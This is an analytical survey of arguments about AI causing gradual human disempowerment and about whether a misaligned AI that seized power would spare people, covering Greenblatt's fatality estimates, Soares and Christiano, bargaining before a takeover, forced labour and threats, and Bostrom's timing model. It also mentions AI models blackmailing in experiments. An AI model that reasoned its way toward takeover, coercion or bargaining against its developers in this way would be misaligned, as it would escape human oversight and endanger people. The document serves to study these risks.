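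Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and this need probably contributed a lot to public schooling and wider voting rights. Depending on people also restrains rulers, because police officers and soldiers can refuse an order. Automated forces that worked as intended would not refuse, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it began.

The state might correct the economy, and culture might correct the state, but these influences can also do damage. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. Even a sensible remedy in one area can move the problem to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a basic income, people can buy what they need, but they then rely on a state that no longer needs to tax them.

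This argument is about incentives and includes no date or probability. Kulveit and colleagues cite a guess by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control in a way that led to its extinction, most likely starting in the 2030s. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates the process and finds that people lose the ability to recover their influence within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with some common safeguards. These numbers come from equations that Sahoo chose, not from data, so they add little evidence about timing.

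### States that live on oil

Countries that rely on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, are the closest comparison to a country whose government doesn't need its people's work. A government with enough oil can pay its bills without taxing its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar in a country that relies on AI profits.

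Saudi Arabia fits this description well. Most of its citizens have a fairly secure livelihood but very little say in how they are governed. For decades the government has relied mainly on oil revenue. It doesn't tax its citizens' wages, it provides free schooling and health care, and it has no elected national parliament. When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, King Abdullah announced roughly $130 billion of spending on housing, pay and benefits, along with 60,000 new security jobs.

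Norway is an exception. It has produced oil since the early 1970s and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. The state puts its oil income into an investment fund, and under its budget rule the government may spend only about 3% of the fund in a normal year.

Much of the difference probably comes from the political system each country had when it found oil. Saudi Arabia was already an absolute monarchy when prospectors struck oil in 1938, whereas Norwegian women had been voting for over half a century when drillers found Norway's first big field in 1969. Oil seems to have helped each country keep its system. If AI wealth did the same, people in established democracies would have less to fear than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, while people living under dictators would have more to fear.

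But Norway is a weaker counterexample than it looks. Taxes on the rest of the economy still pay for most of its public spending, and it needs people to run its hospitals and serve in its army. Its history shows that a democracy can survive great unearned wealth, but not that it can survive when it no longer needs its citizens. No country has yet tried to do without its people altogether, and even the Saudi king needs soldiers who will obey him.

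The Saudi case also complicates the second premise. Foreigners make up about two-fifths of the population and do most of the work in private firms, yet they have even less say than Saudi citizens. Being needed evidently isn't enough to give people influence, although no longer being needed could still make things worse.

### Competition among AI systems

Raymond Arnold, who writes about AI risk, worries more about how AI systems would treat one another and what that would mean for people. He assumes for the sake of argument that the early systems are roughly friendly, none of them dominates, defences keep pace with attacks, and an agreement protects Earth. He still guesses that within about 10 to 80 years most biological humans would die, die out or have to give up their human form to keep up.

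He applies the logic of natural selection to AI systems, drawing on the economist Robin Hanson. AI systems can copy and modify themselves. Some will try harder than others to acquire resources, and so will their copies. At first this does little harm, because the solar system has plenty of unused matter and energy. Once others have claimed all of it, a system can grow only by taking resources from someone else, and land that supports humans could support more machines instead.

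Small differences in growth add up quickly. Suppose one group of AI systems starts with 1% of all resources and doubles its holdings every year, while the rest start with 99% and grow by 50% a year. After 16 years, each group has half. Superintelligent systems might also go through hundreds or thousands of years of change in a single year, so any concern for humans could disappear before anyone agreed how to protect it.

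Arnold illustrates the temptation with the computer game Factorio, in which a stranded traveller has to build an industry to get home. Arnold tried to play without hurting the planet's native creatures. Then he needed oil, and the only field he could find was in the middle of one of their colonies. He eventually found another, but it took a long time, and the creatures attacked his mines anyway. A player who cared a little less would have cleared the colony and got home sooner. The game isn't evidence, but empires have often behaved the same way.

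He acknowledges a gap in the argument. AI systems that cared about anything besides growth could see the danger coming and agree to prevent it. He accepts that this would solve the problem if they acted while they still held most of the power, but he thinks enforcing such an agreement would take an authority with almost godlike power and judgement. He is also only moderately confident in his conclusion.

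Human societies offer some reason to doubt it. The Hutterites, a religious community in North America, have traditionally had very large families, but they have not come to dominate the continent. Today, companies rather than AI systems generally decide how many copies of a system exist, mostly according to what customers will pay for, so competition favours models that people find useful. Arnold's process would begin in earnest only if AI systems controlled their own copying and owned what they acquired.

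### Living well without power

Matthew Barnett agrees that people will probably lose their power, even if the transition is peaceful and governments regulate AI strictly, but he is far less worried about it. Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. He expects people to live on interest, dividends, asset sales, welfare payments, charity and help from relatives, and some to work in jobs where customers prefer a human, such as childcare. He thinks automation will create so much wealth that providing for everyone will be easy.

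He doesn't need every item on this list to work out, because in a rich enough economy one generous source of income would be enough. But many people own nothing that pays interest or dividends, and there would probably be far fewer jobs that required a human than people who wanted work. Most people would then depend on welfare or charity, and somebody else would decide how much they got.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online forum post, describes a similar future but considers it a great loss. It argues that AI systems that cared even slightly about people could give them excellent lives using a tiny share of the available resources. But people could never get more than that share, which would limit what they and their descendants could become. One reader replied that the balance would be fragile, because AI systems that valued people slightly less might not keep them alive.

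Barnett also denies that a peaceful loss of power is necessarily bad. He objects mainly to AI systems seizing power by force or against the law, and he would consider it bad if many people became destitute, whoever was to blame. But he thinks that if AI systems matter morally, people could let them inherit the future as they let their children inherit it. He points out that many aristocrats benefited from industrialisation even though their class lost its dominance.

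A critic asked whether Barnett would hand over his belongings on the same grounds, since anyone can make a defeat acceptable by deciding to care about the winner. Parents also have good reason to expect their children to care about them, whereas nobody knows whether AI systems would care about people. A process can also be legal and peaceful without people having agreed to it. Britain's handloom weavers, for example, mostly lost their living without anybody breaking a law. Barnett's argument works best for people who would freely choose to share power with AI, and is much weaker as a reason to impose that choice on everyone else.

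### Would owning capital be enough?

In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that people should not rely on owning AI companies and living off them as landlords live off rent. His main example is the landed aristocracy, which controlled politics and owned most of the capital before the Industrial Revolution. Industry needed enormous investment, so the aristocrats should have been in a perfect position to profit from it, but within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force.

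Millidge thinks this happened partly because the most valuable capital changed from farmland to factories and railways, and owning farmland didn't give people a share of them. Today's investors could try to avoid the same outcome by buying a share of everything, but index funds leave out new private firms, where much of the growth in an economic revolution happens. Some of these firms also need little outside money. Investors can't tell in advance exactly how much a new business will earn, so they can't charge it the most it would pay for capital, and some of the gains stay with whoever runs it.

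Suppose an AI-run firm borrows $100 million at 10% interest, earns 30% a year on everything it invests, and reinvests what is left after paying the interest. After four years it can repay the loan and still have about $124 million. Once it does, the lenders have received everything they asked for, but they no longer have any influence over the firm.

Britain's history partly supports Millidge. Landowners' share of national income fell during industrialisation, but total income grew a great deal, so landowners as a group may well have become richer. One of Millidge's readers objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this average leaves out the families that lost everything to revolution, conquest or land reform.

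A bigger weakness of the comparison is that the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats could own property, while the law doesn't currently let AI systems own any. As long as that remains true, the gains from new firms will go to other humans, though people who own almost nothing may get little of them. Another reader pointed out that if AI systems reliably worked to enrich their owners, someone with a tenth of the capital would also command a tenth of the AI workers. Millidge therefore makes a better case that today's investors could lose their position than that humanity as a whole will.

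### Would voters allow it?

Barak expects democracy to protect people's livelihoods because a vote, unlike a wage, doesn't depend on anyone needing the voter's work. But *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* lists a "permanent underclass and overclass" among the ways the transition could go wrong, perhaps with people who made their fortunes in AI at the top.

Pensioners are good evidence for Barak's view of democracy. They do little paid work, yet in most rich democracies they vote in large numbers and governments are wary of cutting their pensions. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, also thinks economic growth and democratic governments' ability to respond may soften AI's effects, though he warns that inequality could make democracies less stable. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* (2026) argues that AI itself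 will not produce such a class, but that an AI-funded basic income could.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing laws mean. Voters could throw out such a government, but the next one might consult the same systems. Pensioners also live in countries that other people run, but workers have a reason to protect them because most expect to be pensioners themselves one day. That reason wouldn't apply to AI systems.

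Barak's overclass also holds most of the political power, so once it existed, voters might be unable to do anything about it. He is probably right that democracy would protect people's incomes as long as elections decided who governed and officials carried out the result. But voters might not notice, or object, if they kept their incomes and lost their influence.

### Resistance outside elections

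People can also strike, protest and sabotage. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises accounts of gradual loss of influence for treating people almost as spectators. He argues that these accounts include plenty of feedback that worsens the danger but none that limits it. Past upheavals produced organised resistance, such as the Luddites', and he sees signs of it again in hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt AI training data, and union action in creative industries. Many of the workers whose jobs AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

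He imagines that some societies could split into "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on AI, and radicals who want to stop it. People's relationships with AI could deepen the split, since some might grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others might resent AI systems that restricted their choices. The Claude study found that users sometimes hand over personal decisions and sometimes regret it, which is compatible with both reactions.

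Jedlička also doubts that everyone would lose influence together. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger worker protections than the United States, and China's Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point when people's expectations of superintelligence change society enough to redirect the technology, possibly before superintelligence exists. AI companies' pauses in 2026 were a small step in that direction.

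Jedlička is right that a smooth decline without serious opposition is unlikely, but resistance can fail. The British army helped suppress the Luddites, for example. He accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in power and that some paths may still end in disempowerment.

Differences between countries in how much influence people keep may not last either. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to preserve people's influence, the most powerful economies could be those where people have the least influence. The pressure this creates depends on how much those countries would have to give up, which nobody knows.

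Strikes also lose their force once employers no longer need the strikers, so people would have to secure lasting rights before then. A rapid transition would leave them less time to do so.

### Testing the third premise

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that AI could replace a great deal of human work. The argument depends most on the third premise's further claim that votes and legal rights also lose their force when nobody needs people's work. If this is false, people could stop working and still govern themselves, and they could correct a bad turn in the economy or culture. The evidence so far is mixed. Norway and the pensioners count against the premise and Saudi Arabia counts somewhat in its favour, but none of these cases comes close to full automation.

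Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, how much money these systems spend without supervision, and who creates the books, films and articles that people consume. They also suggest measuring how complex laws become, as a sign of whether people can still understand them. These measures would be useful, but most show how far AI has replaced people, not whether people have lost influence as a result. Wages would be a poor warning sign, because in Korinek and Suh's model they can rise for years before collapsing.

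A better test would measure both. Researchers could survey what most citizens want on a fixed set of issues each year, record how often the government does it, and compare places where the state relies heavily on taxing wages with places where it doesn't. If governments became less responsive as their revenue from taxing wages fell, and other changes couldn't explain it, that would be strong evidence for the premise. Finding that they stayed equally responsive while AI took over most work would count strongly against it.

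Researchers could also test whether people can still take decisions back from AI systems. A tax office or a court could switch off its AI systems for a week each year and record which tasks its staff could still do. If the list got shorter every year, officials would be losing the ability to overrule the AI, even if they still had the legal right to.

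## Whether AI systems that took over would spare people

Researchers who fear that misaligned AI systems will seize effectively all power from humans disagree about whether the people alive at the time would survive. Their estimates of the share who would die range from about half to nearly everyone. The probabilities in this debate are all judgements, because no such takeover has happened.

### Soares's case that everyone would die

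Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares's earlier essay *But why would the AI kill us?* considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people.

Such an AI has some goal, and more energy and material would help it reach that goal. Yudkowsky's best-known line on the subject is that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else." Living things also contain a lot of energy. A superintelligence could harvest forests, fields and people as well as the sun, and would gain from doing so as long as they yielded more energy than it took to collect.

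If the AI took the sun apart or enclosed it in solar collectors, Earth would freeze and people would die even if the AI never attacked them. Humanity would also have just shown that it can build a superintelligence, and the next one might be a serious rival to the first. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than watching them forever to make sure they didn't build another.

He accepts that an AI would keep people around if it liked having them. The number of horses fell sharply when cars replaced them, but there are still plenty because some people enjoy them. But he thinks that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. In a 2025 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, he argued that small gaps between what an AI does in training and what its developers want can become very large once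 the AI is smarter.

Soares is probably right that everyone would die if an AI were indifferent and all-powerful. But he did not mean the essay to show that AI systems will be indifferent, and most of the disagreement is about whether they will be.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that the chance of a takeover killing billions is more like 50% than 99%. He gave the same figure in a comment on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, another of Soares's essays. In that comment, he also called a takeover a serious and irreversible step that would probably be a mistake even if it did not kill billions.

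Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people. With so little to gain, even a very faint preference for keeping people alive, or for getting rid of them, would decide whether it spared them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly give up far more than that to preserve nature or to respect gods they don't believe in. Preferences form messily, so he sees no reason to be confident that an AI would not care at all about the civilisation that created it.

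He still thinks many people might die, but mainly for other reasons. AI systems at war with one another might have to expand as fast as possible to avoid losing. A fairly weak AI might kill people, or threaten to, because it had no safer way to win. Or an AI might have a goal that leaves no room for people, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre. He thinks each of these is more likely than an AI killing people out of pure indifference.

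Soares answered that he had not thought much about these details, because he cares more about who controls the universe in the long run. He expects one AI to gain a decisive lead quickly, so he doubts that AIs would fight long wars over resources. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about "something kinda like humans". But it might then build an improved version of humanity instead of keeping existing people, much as humans who wanted to preserve nature might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered. Soares counts replacing people in this way as killing everyone, so the two men disagree partly about what counts as survival, as well as about what an AI would want.

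### Greenblatt's three causes of death

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive, on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. He gives a number for nearly every step of the argument, but he calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He considers three causes of death.

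The takeover itself could kill people. An AI only slightly stronger than humanity might start a pandemic to win, or kill most people afterwards because they still threatened it. Failed attempts could also kill many. But killing people can provoke a stronger response, and people can be useful allies. Greenblatt points out that human coups usually kill few people. His critics reply that coup leaders want a population to rule, whereas an AI might not. One reader fears an AI would start a nuclear war, because machines could survive it better than people. Greenblatt thinks a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity.

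Industrial expansion, meaning very fast growth of factories, robots and energy use run by AI, could kill people as a side effect, for example by boiling the oceans. Humanity now uses roughly 20 terawatts of power, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use on the ground doubled every year, it would match that sunlight in under 13 years and make the planet far too hot for people. Greenblatt thinks this expansion would kill everyone unless the AI had a reason to prevent it.

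An AI might also want people dead, or want to change them so much that they were no longer the same people. Humans figure heavily in AI training, so an AI could end up with strange desires about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on goals less specific than the fate of people now alive.

### What sparing people would cost

The main drawback of sparing people, for the AI, would be delay. It could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, slow down while it moved everyone into them, and then resume expanding. Greenblatt thinks this would probably take less than a month and very likely less than a year.

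A month's delay matters so little because the AI could go on to settle other galaxies. The universe is expanding, so each year some galaxies move permanently out of reach, but this takes billions of years to make much difference. As a rough estimate, if the AI lost access to resources at a steady rate over ten billion years, a month's delay would lose it one part in 120 billion, and a year's delay one part in ten billion. Both are well under the billionth that Greenblatt gives as his upper limit.

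How well people lived would depend on how much the AI was willing to give up for them. Leaving Earth habitable would set the AI back more than moving people into shelters, because it would have to do more of its building in space. Greenblatt guesses that this would delay it by less than three years, and probably by less than one. Uploading people, which means scanning their brains and running them as software, might take fewer resources than either option. He thinks it could use as little as a trillionth of what the AI has.

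In the LessWrong discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one critic objected that a tiny share of the universe is still an enormous amount, since a single galaxy contains about a hundred billion stars. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents spends her whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. An AI that cared slightly about people might likewise use every galaxy for something it liked better.

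Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of caring, in which an AI spends a small fraction of its resources on people, however much it has. Humans often behave this way. Even people who try to do the most good would mostly refuse to kill everyone on a planet in exchange for another galaxy. His critic thinks it would be strange for an advanced AI to share this habit. The objection is serious, because the fact that sparing people would take few resources protects them only if the AI is willing to set aside a small fraction for them.

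### When so small a cost would go unpaid

Even an AI that cared a little about people might let them die if it was impatient, because it would see a month's delay to spare them as a far greater loss than a month's share of the distant future. Greenblatt sees a danger if that loss, by the AI's own values, exceeds one part in a million. He adds that impatient AI systems would be less likely to attempt a takeover, since they would have to wait for the rewards.

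Several AI systems might also be racing one another. If one of them stopped for two days to build shelters, it could lose much of its share of the solar system to the others, and the delay could even decide which of them owns it all. The same delay would make almost no difference to AI systems as a group, so they could avoid this problem by agreeing to slow down together, if they trusted one another enough.

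An AI might also favour sparing people but never get round to it. Human organisations are known for neglecting small, inexpensive tasks unrelated to their main work. A company may approve of saving the pond behind its new warehouse and still pour concrete over it because nobody was in charge of the pond. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might be better at such tasks, but he doesn't rule this failure out.

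### Why an AI might care slightly

An AI might pick up some concern for people from its training. In the incidents of 2026, AI agents gave people's interests some weight, but too little. No one knows whether such concern would survive as a model became vastly more capable.

An AI system that took over might also spare people in case it later met aliens who cared about humanity and would reward it for having kept people alive. Some researchers extend this idea to beings the AI can never contact, through what they call acausal trade. Each side works out what the other would want and provides it, expecting the other to reason in the same way. Christiano gives the example of a civilisation that simulates AI systems which wrongly believe they have won a war, and rewards those that behave kindly. A real AI could not be sure it was outside such a simulation, and sparing people would use few of its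 resources while making a reward possible if it was inside one.

Soares accepts that an AI might store scans of people's brains and sell them to aliens, but he doubts this is likely, and he thinks that in most versions people would die in the ordinary sense of the word. Another reader of Greenblatt's notes argued that aliens might prefer perfect frozen copies to living people who had spent a million years in a shelter. Greenblatt answered that he would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something nearly as bad for people as death.

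### The estimate step by step

Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, from its own preferences or from trade. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a 68% chance that the motive exists and is enough, which he rounds to 70%.

He then makes two small adjustments. He sees a 30% chance that the AI cares about people a good deal, meaning more than one part in a thousand, and this would overcome most of the obstacles. Some AI systems might also not want to expand quickly. That leaves a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity. The other two causes add to the danger:

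| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---:|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die, on average |
| Active motives to kill | 4% | 8% chance of very many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die, on average |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial expansion has not already killed everyone. The chances of extinction add up to about 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he estimates that 35% of people die. His final sum is:

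0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51

Greenblatt doesn't show how he reached the 35%. Combining the remaining deaths from the three causes as if they were independent gives about 36%, so his figure is roughly consistent with his inputs, though the inputs themselves may be wrong.

In an earlier comment on Soares's essay, he put the chance that a takeover kills more than 99% of people at 50%, and later lowered it to about 20%. After the notes came out, he became somewhat more pessimistic and raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%.

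### Which input matters most

A reader of Greenblatt's notes followed the same reasoning but could not put the chance that an AI would care slightly about people above 10 to 15%. This critic gave only 1% to training leaving an AI with the right sort of preference, arguing that developers who had managed to make an AI care about people in a lasting way would have solved so much of the alignment problem that the AI would not have taken over. The critic gave another 1% to trade with humans in other branches of a quantum multiverse, and 5 to 10% to trade with aliens.

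A simplified version of the estimate shows how much this matters. If an AI has no motive to spare people, assume that everyone dies. Greenblatt's total of 51% then implies that about 42% of people die, on average, when some slight care exists. If *c* is the chance of slight care:

expected fatalities = (1 − *c*) + 0.42 × *c*

| Chance of slight care | Whose figure | Expected fatalities |
|---:|---|---:|
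| 85% | Greenblatt's notes | 51% |
| 35% | Greenblatt's later figure for the AI's own preferences, ignoring trade | 80% |
| 15% | The critic's upper figure | 91% |
| 10% | The critic's lower figure | 94% |

The chance of slight care has a larger effect on Greenblatt's result than any other input. Cutting it from 85 to 15% adds 40 percentage points. Doubling the chance that slight care fails, from 20 to 40%, would add at most 17 points, and doubling the death toll of the takeover itself would add at most 21.

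Much of Greenblatt's optimism also depends on trade. In the LessWrong discussion, he put the chance that an AI would care enough on its own to spare people at 35%. He put the chance that trade would give it enough reason to do so at 75%, at least if the AI took such trade seriously and nobody offered more for something else. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%, almost exactly his original figure. He agrees that they are linked, which would lower the combined chance.

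Nobody has observed a trade of this kind, and it may be impossible. Someone who gives such a trade no weight, but otherwise agrees with Greenblatt, would expect about 80% of people to die. The critic's figure of 1% for the AI's own preferences looks too confident in the other direction, since nobody understands how those preferences form.

Another reply to Greenblatt reaches 89%, but for a different reason. Its author thinks a takeover is very unlikely to kill about half of humanity. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Armies, hospitals and power grids can keep most people alive until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. Similarly, roughly half of fatal airliner accidents kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill a middling share. An AI might also act irrationally and destroy humanity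 even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests.

That author's overall forecast, which includes futures without a takeover, gives a 29% chance that everyone dies or only a tiny remnant survives in something like a zoo. It gives 8% to outcomes in which between 1 and 99% of people die, and 63% to outcomes in which fewer than 1% do. The 89% seems to come from treating the first two groups as takeovers and assuming that half of humanity dies in the middle group:

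(29 + 8 × 0.5) / (29 + 8) = 89%

This gives almost no probability to a takeover in which few people die. If ten of the 63 points were for such takeovers, the result would fall to about 70%. The reply makes a good case that people would not wait passively for factories to kill them. But an AI that gained control slowly, while everyone trusted it, might face little resistance until it was too late to stop it.

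### Would a misaligned AI bargain with people?

AI systems might spare people because they found them useful. A common objection is that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, argues in *We don't trade with ants* that this comparison is misleading.

Ants could do a lot of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning pipes, guarding crops or mending cracks. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, worth around $3. For perhaps $5 a day, the colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria, while human cleaners charge about $35 an hour. People don't make this deal because they can't explain it to the ants, or even offer to leave them alone if the ants move out of the house. AI systems could talk to people, so they would not face this obstacle.

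Grace's critics answer that trade takes more than the ability to communicate, since slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved. One reply grants that people could understand an offer, keep their side of it and do useful work, but argues that an AI could build machines that did the same work with fewer resources. Soares similarly writes that a capable enough AI would take people apart once it could turn their atoms into a better trading partner.

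Economists point out that both sides can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, but this doesn't guarantee that the weaker side can live on what it earns. Suppose a person needs $20 a day for food and shelter, and a robot can do a day's human work for $1. An AI might still hire the person, but it would have no reason to pay more than $1. It might also want the land that grows the person's food. Grace accepts that people would eventually become less useful to AI systems than ants could be to people, though she doubts this would have to happen as soon as the AI became powerful.

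Some species benefit each other despite being very unequal. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes wolves that leave young baboons alone, apparently because the baboons help them find rodents. It also points out that humans could wipe out bees but protect them for pollination. Bees are not an encouraging example, though, because beekeepers breed them, move them around, take their honey and kill colonies that cause trouble.

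People would have much more to offer before a takeover than after one. They would still own the power stations and data centres, and could still shut the AI down. Suppose an AI thinks a takeover attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding and that its developers will delete it if the attempt fails. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it should prefer any reliable offer worth more than a fifth of what it would gain by winning. An AI that cared mostly about getting some resources, and much less about getting all of them, might settle for far less.

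It would be difficult to make such a deal reliable. The developers might delete the AI as soon as it admitted that its goals differed from theirs, and the AI might break its promises once it became strong enough. Not everyone would accept a deal, either. One reader of Grace's essay guessed that if a homeowner told intelligent ants to leave or die, perhaps 1% would devote themselves to chewing through the house's electrical wires. A homeowner who expected that might not make the offer.

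A misaligned AI would therefore have good reasons to bargain while people could still stop it, but few afterward. Greenblatt's estimate excludes cases where bargaining works, because he doesn't count it as a takeover if AI systems gain power through deals with humans and largely honor those deals.

### Mistreatment short of death

People who survived a takeover could still suffer badly. Greenblatt's figures include some of this harm because he counts people as dead if an AI changes them drastically without their informed consent, in a way they would consider as bad as death. He also counts uploading as death unless the person consents or would be fine with it on reflection. His figure of "half of all people" can therefore include people who survive in some form, whereas the figures for Russia in the 1990s count only literal deaths.

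An AI that took over before it had enough robots might keep people as workers. It would need them to repair power lines, run mines and build the first robot factories, and with constant surveillance it could force them to work. But forced workers can sabotage machines or pretend not to understand, and the AI would be most vulnerable to this while it depended on them. It could instead pay them well, which would cost it little if it controlled the world's money. It might also delay seizing power until it had enough robots, as the AI in *AI 2027* does before it kills people.

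Forced labour of this kind probably wouldn't last long, because a million robots that doubled in number every six months would become a billion within five years. The workers' fate would then depend on whether the AI cared about them. Some of Greenblatt's readers expect an AI to release a deadly virus as soon as it no longer needs human labour.

An AI might also alter people without their consent. Developers train chatbots partly on human approval, and an AI could come to want approval for its own sake. Greenblatt imagines an AI that rewires everyone's brains so that they approve of it. A more ordinary motive would be to make people docile, much as humans bred wolves into obedient dogs.

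There are good reasons to doubt that this would happen to most living people. An AI that wanted admirers could create new ones in software instead of altering eight billion brains. The critic who put the chance of an AI caring slightly about people at 10 to 15% expects this, with crude simulated humans praising the AI around the clock. An AI that only wanted people to be harmless could guard them. In the discussion of Soares's essay, one participant argued that assigning several superintelligent AI police officers to every person would use far less than a trillionth of an AI civilisation's resources.

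Confinement seems the most likely form of mistreatment, because an AI might confine people even if it meant them no harm. It could put them in shelters while its factories ruined the planet, and guard them to stop them from building a rival AI. Life there might be comfortable or miserable, and people would have no say in which. But an AI that cared slightly about what people wanted, and not just about whether they existed, could leave them on Earth instead. Greenblatt thinks this too would probably take less than a billionth of its resources. In the long run, it could even give people their own star, which would take a negligible further share of its resources.

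Threats are the least likely of these dangers, but perhaps the worst. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) warns that an AI that had seized control might not care about the suffering of weaker creatures. It could then hurt people to pressure someone who did care. A fairly weak AI might threaten a city to make a government surrender. After a takeover, an AI might threaten captive humans to pressure another AI, or aliens who valued them. Greenblatt thinks that threats of this last kind could lead to outcomes worse than death.

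A threat is useful only if the other side might give in, and carrying it out gains nothing unless it makes later threats more believable. Greenblatt also finds it unclear why anyone powerful enough to be worth threatening would care so much about this group of people. Christiano sees little in AI training that would reward spite, so he expects AI systems to make threats mainly to get something else. Blackmail by AI models in Anthropic's experiments mostly followed that pattern. Threats would therefore probably be most dangerous during the struggle for power, while governments still had something to surrender.

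## Whether people alive now gain from a faster transition

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. If superintelligence could cure these, a slow and careful transition would mean that many people die before the cures arrive. Some people conclude that those alive now should accept a fairly large risk to reach superintelligence sooner.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made many people worry about AI, now argues in detail that people alive today could gain from a faster transition. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die fairly soon. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. He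 considers only the interests of people who already exist, but does not claim that nothing else matters.

### The break-even rule

Suppose people can expect to live another L0 years without superintelligence, or L1 years if someone builds it and it goes well. Building it kills everyone immediately with probability p. The gamble then gives an average of (1 − p) × L1 years, which is more than L0 when:

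p < 1 − L0/L1

Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, roughly the difference between global life expectancy and the median age. For L1, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of dying at about 0.07%, the level for a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. The break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%.

If medicine added only 20 years, L1 would be 60 and the break-even risk 33%. The 97% figure therefore depends on assuming that AI would more or less abolish ageing, and nobody knows whether that is possible. In the paper on his website, Bostrom calls it "clear" that life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but in the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he calls it "plausible", which fits the evidence better.

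His risk figure can also stand for expected fatalities, in case a failed launch would not kill everyone.

The rule compares building superintelligence now with never building it. But most proposals for a slower transition would only delay it, and Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually. Delaying it to reduce the risk can be worthwhile even when the risk is well below 97%.

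### How fast could medicine improve?

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. That might eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. Bostrom's average person would then have about 117 years left instead of 40, which gives a break-even risk of 66%.

Amodei accepts that intelligence alone can't speed everything up, because cells and animals take time to grow and drugs have to go through clinical trials. He thinks trials are slow partly because most new drugs work only slightly, so researchers need many patients to detect a benefit. Very effective drugs could get through trials faster, as the COVID vaccines did. Treatments for ageing are harder to speed up, because showing that one adds decades of life could take decades unless regulators accepted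 earlier signs that it worked.

Many people would die during such delays, but the break-even risk would hardly change. If treatments took ten years to reach people after a successful launch, 22% of people would die in the meantime at the death rate in Bostrom's model. The break-even risk would fall only from 97.1% to 96.4%, because the survivors would still gain many centuries of life.

Unequal access is a more serious problem. If a fifth of humanity got the full treatment and everyone else got nothing, people would still have 312 years left on average, and the break-even risk would be 87%. But four in five people would have risked their lives for no gain. Amodei guessed that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, though he was less confident about this than about the science.

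### How long is it worth waiting?

Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety research makes AI less dangerous. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year cuts it by 2 percentage points. About 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes during that year, but a fifth of them would have died in the launch anyway, so these deaths lower the average chance of survival by about 2 points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, and the best wait is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, waiting a year gains 5 points and loses just over 1, so the best wait is 9.4 years.

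The model recommends launching once the risk has fallen to:

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

Here m0 is the yearly death rate before launch, m1 is the rate afterwards, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, p* is about 19%, so under this version the best choice is to launch an AI with that chance of killing everyone. If the risk halves every year, waiting reduces it more and p* is about 3%.

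Bostrom then adds other considerations one at a time. The table gives his best waiting times when the risk falls by a tenth each year:

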